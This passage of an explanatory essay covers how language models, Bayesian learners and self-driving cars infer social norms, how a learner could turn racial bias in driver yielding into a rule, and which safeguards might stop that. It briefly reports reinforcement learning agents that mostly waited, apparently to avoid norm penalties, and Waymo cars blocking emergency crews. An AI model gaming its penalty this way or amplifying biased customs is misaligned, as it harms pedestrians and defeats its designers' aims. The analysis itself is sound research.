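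Describing the relevant details in writing raised Gemini 3 Pro's compliance from 22% to 67%, and stating the rule raised it to 70%. Supplying five general norms from a database raised it only to 25%. But this comparison may overstate how much of the difficulty lies in picking out the relevant details, because some descriptions also hint at the norm. The one for private rooms, for example, includes an instruction to consider whether to go in, even though the door is open.

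### Language models and Bayesian learners

No published study seems to have given the same task to a language model and an explicit Bayesian learner. *NormGym* compares its language models with reinforcement learning but not with any Bayesian method. The table therefore compares results from different simulated worlds.

| | Language models in the café | Bayesian newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Most improvement came in the first 50 of 200 steps | Found about 83% of the norms in 300 steps when several were in force |
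| Knowledge supplied in advance | Training text, but no list of norms | A model of how the others plan, and 68 candidate norms |
| Sanctions | Immediate, public and certain | None |
| Form of the inferred norm | Sentences, often with unfounded additions | Logical rules, each with a probability, but many of them false |
| Irrelevant habits | Caused problems on two norms out of eight | Not tested |

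The numbers of steps aren't comparable, because one red X can reveal more than many steps of ordinary behaviour. Still, both kinds of learner seem to need much less experience of a community than model-free reinforcement learning. In the café, the researchers trained separate networks on each norm for a million steps, which succeeded in only 8–13% of episodes. The networks spent more than half their steps waiting, perhaps because waiting avoided the penalty for breaking a norm. But the language models had an advantage because they had already learned a great deal from text.

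The Bayesian newcomer's rules are more precise than the language models' sentences, and it assigns each rule a probability. But it would probably have trouble telling the habit of pausing in the café from a norm. It infers norms from what agents give up, and pausing takes time, so it would tend to accept a rule about pausing if its list contained one. Oldenburg and Tan define a norm by how often people comply, so the pauses would be a norm by their definition. A learner that also used sanctions, like Cranefield and colleagues', could reject the rule once somebody moved without pausing and nobody objected.

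A promising approach is to have a language model propose rules and a separate program calculate how well each rule explains the moves and sanctions. Zandonati and colleagues' robot already divides the work similarly, but only for constraints within a single task. In the café, a program given the fact that every violation brings a sanction would have rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's six-square rule after the first of the 173 moves.

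## Should a machine follow every norm it infers?

A car that has correctly inferred how people drive in a town still has to decide how to drive there. A norm is in force because of what people do and expect of each other, but whether a machine should follow it also depends on whom the norm harms and what the law requires. Both questions have the same answer at the crossing, though the answers can differ for other norms on the same road.

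### Speeding as a custom

Suppose the speed limit on a road is 50 km/h, nearly everyone drives at 60, and drivers flash their lights at anyone who keeps to 50. Driving at 60 is then a norm under Malle and colleagues' definition, because enough people do it and demand it of others.

Speeding isn't a good norm just because it is common. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs 44% more road to brake from 60 than from 50. Pedestrians bear much of the extra risk and have no say in the custom. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call the rule against speeding "important", meaning that one person's compliance directly benefits somebody else. They also point out that even a numerical speed limit needs interpreting when visibility is poor or children are nearby.

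More observation would make the car surer that the custom exists, but wouldn't tell it whether to drive at 50 or 60.

### Who gets a stop

Drivers don't stop equally readily for everyone. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, sent three Black and three White men to a zebra crossing in Portland, Oregon. All six were in their twenties, had similar builds and wore the same clothes. Each stood on the kerb, turned towards the traffic and waited for a driver to stop. These are the results of 88 crossings:

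| | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| First car stopped | 55.6% | 48.8% |
| Average number of cars that passed | 0.98 | 2.02 |
| Two or more cars passed | 22.2% | 45.2% |
| Average wait | 7.4 s | 9.8 s |

The difference in the first row could easily be chance, but the other three are statistically significant. Oregon law requires drivers to stop only once a pedestrian has stepped into the crossing, so the experiment measured courtesy rather than obedience to the law. Each group had only three men, so individual differences, such as how confidently they looked at drivers, could explain part of the gap.

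Later studies are mixed. Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017), in *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, tested another Portland crossing before and after the city painted stripes on it and put up signs. Before the changes, a driver stopped in only 18.8% of trials, and race made little difference. Afterwards, a driver stopped in 96.8% of trials, but the first car stopped for 59% of White pedestrians and 49% of Black ones, although average waiting times were about the same for both groups. The gap was about 10 percentage points among both men and women, but only one Black woman took part in the second phase.

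In Las Vegas, *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017) compared how drivers treated one Black and one White woman. At a crossing in a high-income area, more cars drove through while the Black woman was in the road than while the White woman was, but drivers didn't treat her worse when she was at the kerb. Coughenour, Abelar and colleagues (2020), in *Estimated car cost as a predictor of driver yielding behaviors for pedestrians*, found that 31% of cars yielded to White pedestrians and 25% to others, but race had no significant effect once they allowed for other factors.

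The largest study, *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors* by Haddad, Podnar and colleagues, analysed 2,767 encounters in ordinary traffic at two junctions in Austin, Texas, where the law required drivers to yield. Drivers failed to yield in 13.3% of the encounters. Allowing for factors such as whether the pedestrian was crossing illegally, drivers were 22% more likely to fail to yield to Black and Brown pedestrians than to White ones. They were also 85% more likely to fail to yield to people who looked over 40, and 113% more likely for people with visible signs of homelessness. Ordinary pedestrians differ in more ways than matched volunteers do, so race may not explain all of the 22% difference. Still, a bias against Black pedestrians seems likely in at least some places, though its size is uncertain.

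### How a learner would turn the bias into a rule

A learner that sees only behaviour has no reason to treat this bias differently from any other pattern. Suppose it sees the first cars at Kahn and colleagues' marked crossing, and its inputs include pedestrians' appearance, as camera images do. As in the earlier example, stopping costs 6 seconds and β is 0.5 per second. The learner then looks for the penalty for driving past that would make drivers stop as often as they do:

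penalty = 6 + ln(share who stop ÷ share who don't) / 0.5

| Pedestrian | Drivers who stop | Inferred penalty for driving past | What a car that minimises its total cost does |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 59% | 6.7 s | Always stops |
| Black | 49% | 5.9 s | Never stops |

The learner has inferred that drivers owe Black pedestrians less. A car that yielded at the same rates as human drivers would reproduce this bias, but this car makes it much worse. It yields whenever the delay is smaller than the penalty for not yielding, and the 6-second delay falls between the penalties for the two groups. A 10-point difference among human drivers therefore becomes the difference between always yielding to one group and never yielding to the other.

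On Bicchieri's account, the bias probably isn't a social norm. Goddard and colleagues suspect that it comes from attitudes drivers may not know they have, which could affect drivers even if nobody expects them to drive past. A learner that looked for expectations or rebukes might therefore reject the bias as a norm, whereas one that defines norms by how often people comply could accept it. But better inference helps only when the bias isn't a norm. If drivers in some town did expect each other to ignore Black pedestrians, an accurate learner would infer that norm, and a car would still be wrong to follow it.

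Goddard and colleagues also suggest that drivers may copy the car in front, since the racial gap was larger after the first driver failed to stop. Coughenour and colleagues found that cars on the same crossing attempt behaved almost identically, with a correlation of 0.95, so an observer can't treat each car as independent evidence.

### The case for conforming

A machine that ignores local customs is hard to predict and can delay everyone. Conforming may even help other people coordinate, as when pedestrians kept further right around a robot that also kept right.

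IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026) gives the example of a car behind a cyclist on a narrow road with a solid centre line. A car that follows only the traffic rules will stay there while a queue builds behind it. Many human drivers would presumably wait for a clear stretch and cross the line.

Conforming can have value even when a rule seems pointless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. Their example is the arrows of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men use only dark feathers and keep their arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A machine that learned only what makes an arrow fly would drop most of these practices. But the one man who made longer arrows with bright feathers was mocked and had no social life in the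 village.

The proposed explanation is that silly rules show people whether their neighbours enforce rules in general. In the model, each member of a group either always punishes violations or never does. Belonging to the group pays only if more than half of the members are punishers, and nobody knows the true share. A member's estimate is

α / (α + β)

where α and β represent the punishers and non-punishers the member has seen, including some imaginary ones that stand for earlier beliefs. (This β has nothing to do with rationality.) With α at 30 and β at 20, the estimate is 60%, and meeting one more non-punisher lowers it only to 59%. With α at 1.2 and β at 0.8, the estimate is also 60%, but a single non-punisher lowers it to 40%. Members who are this unsure may leave a group that is worth staying in.

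Silly rules give them more evidence at little risk, because a member loses nothing when somebody breaks one. If nine rules in ten are silly, members see ten encounters for every one that could hurt them. The researchers simulated 1,000 groups of 100 in each of several situations:

| True share of punishers | Members' confidence in their estimate | Effect of having many silly rules |
|---|---|---|
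| 60% | High | Groups shrink and collapse more often, unless the rules are very cheap to enforce |
| 60% | Low | More groups survive, if enforcement is cheap |
| 40% | Low | Groups collapse sooner, if enforcement is cheap |

The last result is also a benefit, because members of those groups are better off leaving. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to reinforcement learning agents.

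The argument depends on the model's assumption that people who enforce silly rules also enforce important ones. If the neighbour who complains about feathers would ignore a theft, people can't learn from the complaints how safe the group is. The model also adds encounters involving silly rules on top of those involving important ones, so they never take time that people need for something else.

Even if the argument is right, it doesn't support following every norm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a machine that treats all enforced rules as equally important will make bad compromises when it can't follow them all. It should give up the silly ones first. The biased pattern of yielding isn't silly in their sense, because it leaves particular people waiting at the kerb.

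### The case for restraint

The law is one reason not to follow a custom, since it sometimes requires more than the custom does. Streetsblog's *Most Milwaukee Drivers Don't Yield to Pedestrians at Crosswalks* (2018) reports a study of crossings where the law required drivers to stop but they yielded properly only 16% of the time, so a car that learned from them would learn not to yield.

Fairness is another concern, and it is more pressing with machines because every car in a fleet can run the same biased software. Suppose the cost-minimising car from the earlier example makes up a fifth of the traffic, and human drivers don't change. The share of cars that stop for White pedestrians rises from 59% to 67%, and the share that stop for Black pedestrians falls from 49% to 39%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 28. A new learner trained on this traffic would infer penalties of 7.4 and 5.1 seconds.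 It would conclude with even more confidence that drivers owe Black pedestrians less, partly because its training data would include the behaviour of an earlier version of itself.

Human drivers might then change too. In Gächter and colleagues' traffic light task, fewer people waited after seeing others jump the light.

A fleet could also change a custom for the better. If the same cars stopped for everyone, 67% of cars would stop for White pedestrians and 59% for Black ones, which improves both rates and slightly narrows the gap. But a company would be changing a town's customs without asking its residents, who might not like the next change it made.

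Fleets of self-driving cars that ignore silly rules could also weaken harmless customs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether such fleets would leave people with less evidence about whether others enforce the important rules. They also ask whether machines that enforce silly rules would make those rules more rigid and less useful as signals. They leave both questions open.

### Driverless cars and the law in 2026

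Authorities haven't settled how to hold driverless cars to the written rules, let alone the unwritten ones. According to DeGeurin (2026), in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, police and state governments in the United States are still working out how to punish driverless taxi companies such as Waymo and Zoox. In one recent incident, as many as five Waymo cars blocked police and emergency crews on their way to a shooting in Austin.

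In Atlanta, Waymo cars became notorious for running school bus stops and stopping in junctions. Srinivas Peeta, an engineer at Georgia Tech, responded to the complaints in AJC's *Gridlock Guy*, an opinion column on traffic. He said companies are liable for what their cars do, but the punishments vary by jurisdiction.

Few of these incidents look like a car following custom instead of law, since human drivers don't customarily block emergency crews. They show that a car can violate the law and local expectations at once. Peeta also points out that people manage human drivers' behaviour by beckoning, shouting and waving, but driverless cars understand such signals less well and sometimes freeze. A rebuke that would correct a human driver may therefore have no useful effect on a machine.

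Lucas Suryana's doctoral research at Delft is one response to the conflict between law and custom. He developed an extra layer for a car's control system that accounts for people's reasons and expectations as well as traffic rules and safety. IO+ gives no test results, so it is hard to tell how often such a car would break a rule, or whether it would do so only when it should.

Another Delft project, carried out with Waymo, models how people brake and swerve to avoid a crash. Waymo compares its cars' performance with the model's, so it can learn from human drivers without its cars having to copy them.

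### Would the proposed safeguards work?

One safeguard is to require a person to approve each inferred norm. This requires rules that people can read, such as logical formulas. A sensible reviewer would reject "stop for waiting pedestrians unless they are Black", but a learner might instead propose "if the car in front didn't stop, don't stop either", which sounds like a reasonable precaution against being hit from behind. If Goddard and colleagues are right that drivers copy each other, that rule would pass on much of the bias. Reviewers therefore need to see how a rule would affect different groups as well as its wording. They would also need time, since FLoRA alone produced 124 rules. Even then, reviewers who grew up with a custom may not notice anything wrong with it.

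A second approach is to reject norms that fail a legal or ethical test. A legal filter would stop the car from speeding and make it yield in Milwaukee. It would also keep the car behind the cyclist, and it would miss the bias in Portland, because a driver there can legally pass anyone still on the kerb.

An ethical filter could require the car to treat pedestrians of all races alike. Hiding race from the learner might not achieve this, because other details, such as the neighbourhood, might stand in for it. Testing the finished car on matched pedestrians would be more reliable. The test would have to measure where the car stops as well as whether it stops. At the marked crossing in Portland, drivers who yielded stopped beyond the painted stop line for 71% of Black men but 48% of White men. Equal treatment isn't enough on its own, since a car that never stopped for anybody would pass. At the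 unmarked crossing, race made little difference mainly because hardly any drivers stopped.

The most flexible safeguard is to have the machine reason about what a norm is for. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes treating a rule as a stored answer to the question of what the people it affects would agree to. When circumstances change, the machine can reconsider that question. For example, a sign reserving a road for emergency vehicles might no longer apply once the emergency is over.

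This works well for the bias, because Black pedestrians would not agree to a rule that made them wait longer. It also works for passing the cyclist. The solid line is presumably there to prevent head-on collisions, so crossing it might be acceptable if the car can see that nothing is coming and can leave the cyclist plenty of room. Speeding is harder, because a car could reason, as many speeding drivers do, that 60 is safe on an empty road, and it may fail to account for a child behind a parked van.

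Silly rules cause the opposite problem. A machine that looked for a purpose for the dark-feather rule would find none and might drop the rule, even though it could still help the group. Or the machine might invent a purpose and apply the rule in the wrong situations.

Reasoning of this kind is also harder to check. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) discusses the same trade-off in the written principles that companies use to train language models. Clear rules are predictable and easy to evaluate but can lead to bad results in situations nobody foresaw, whereas judgement can adapt as circumstances change. A car's designers could limit the damage from mistakes by letting it decide to be more cautious than the law requires, but requiring a person's approval for it to be less cautious. The car would stop for everyone at the kerb and keep to 50, but it would need permission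 to pass the cyclist.
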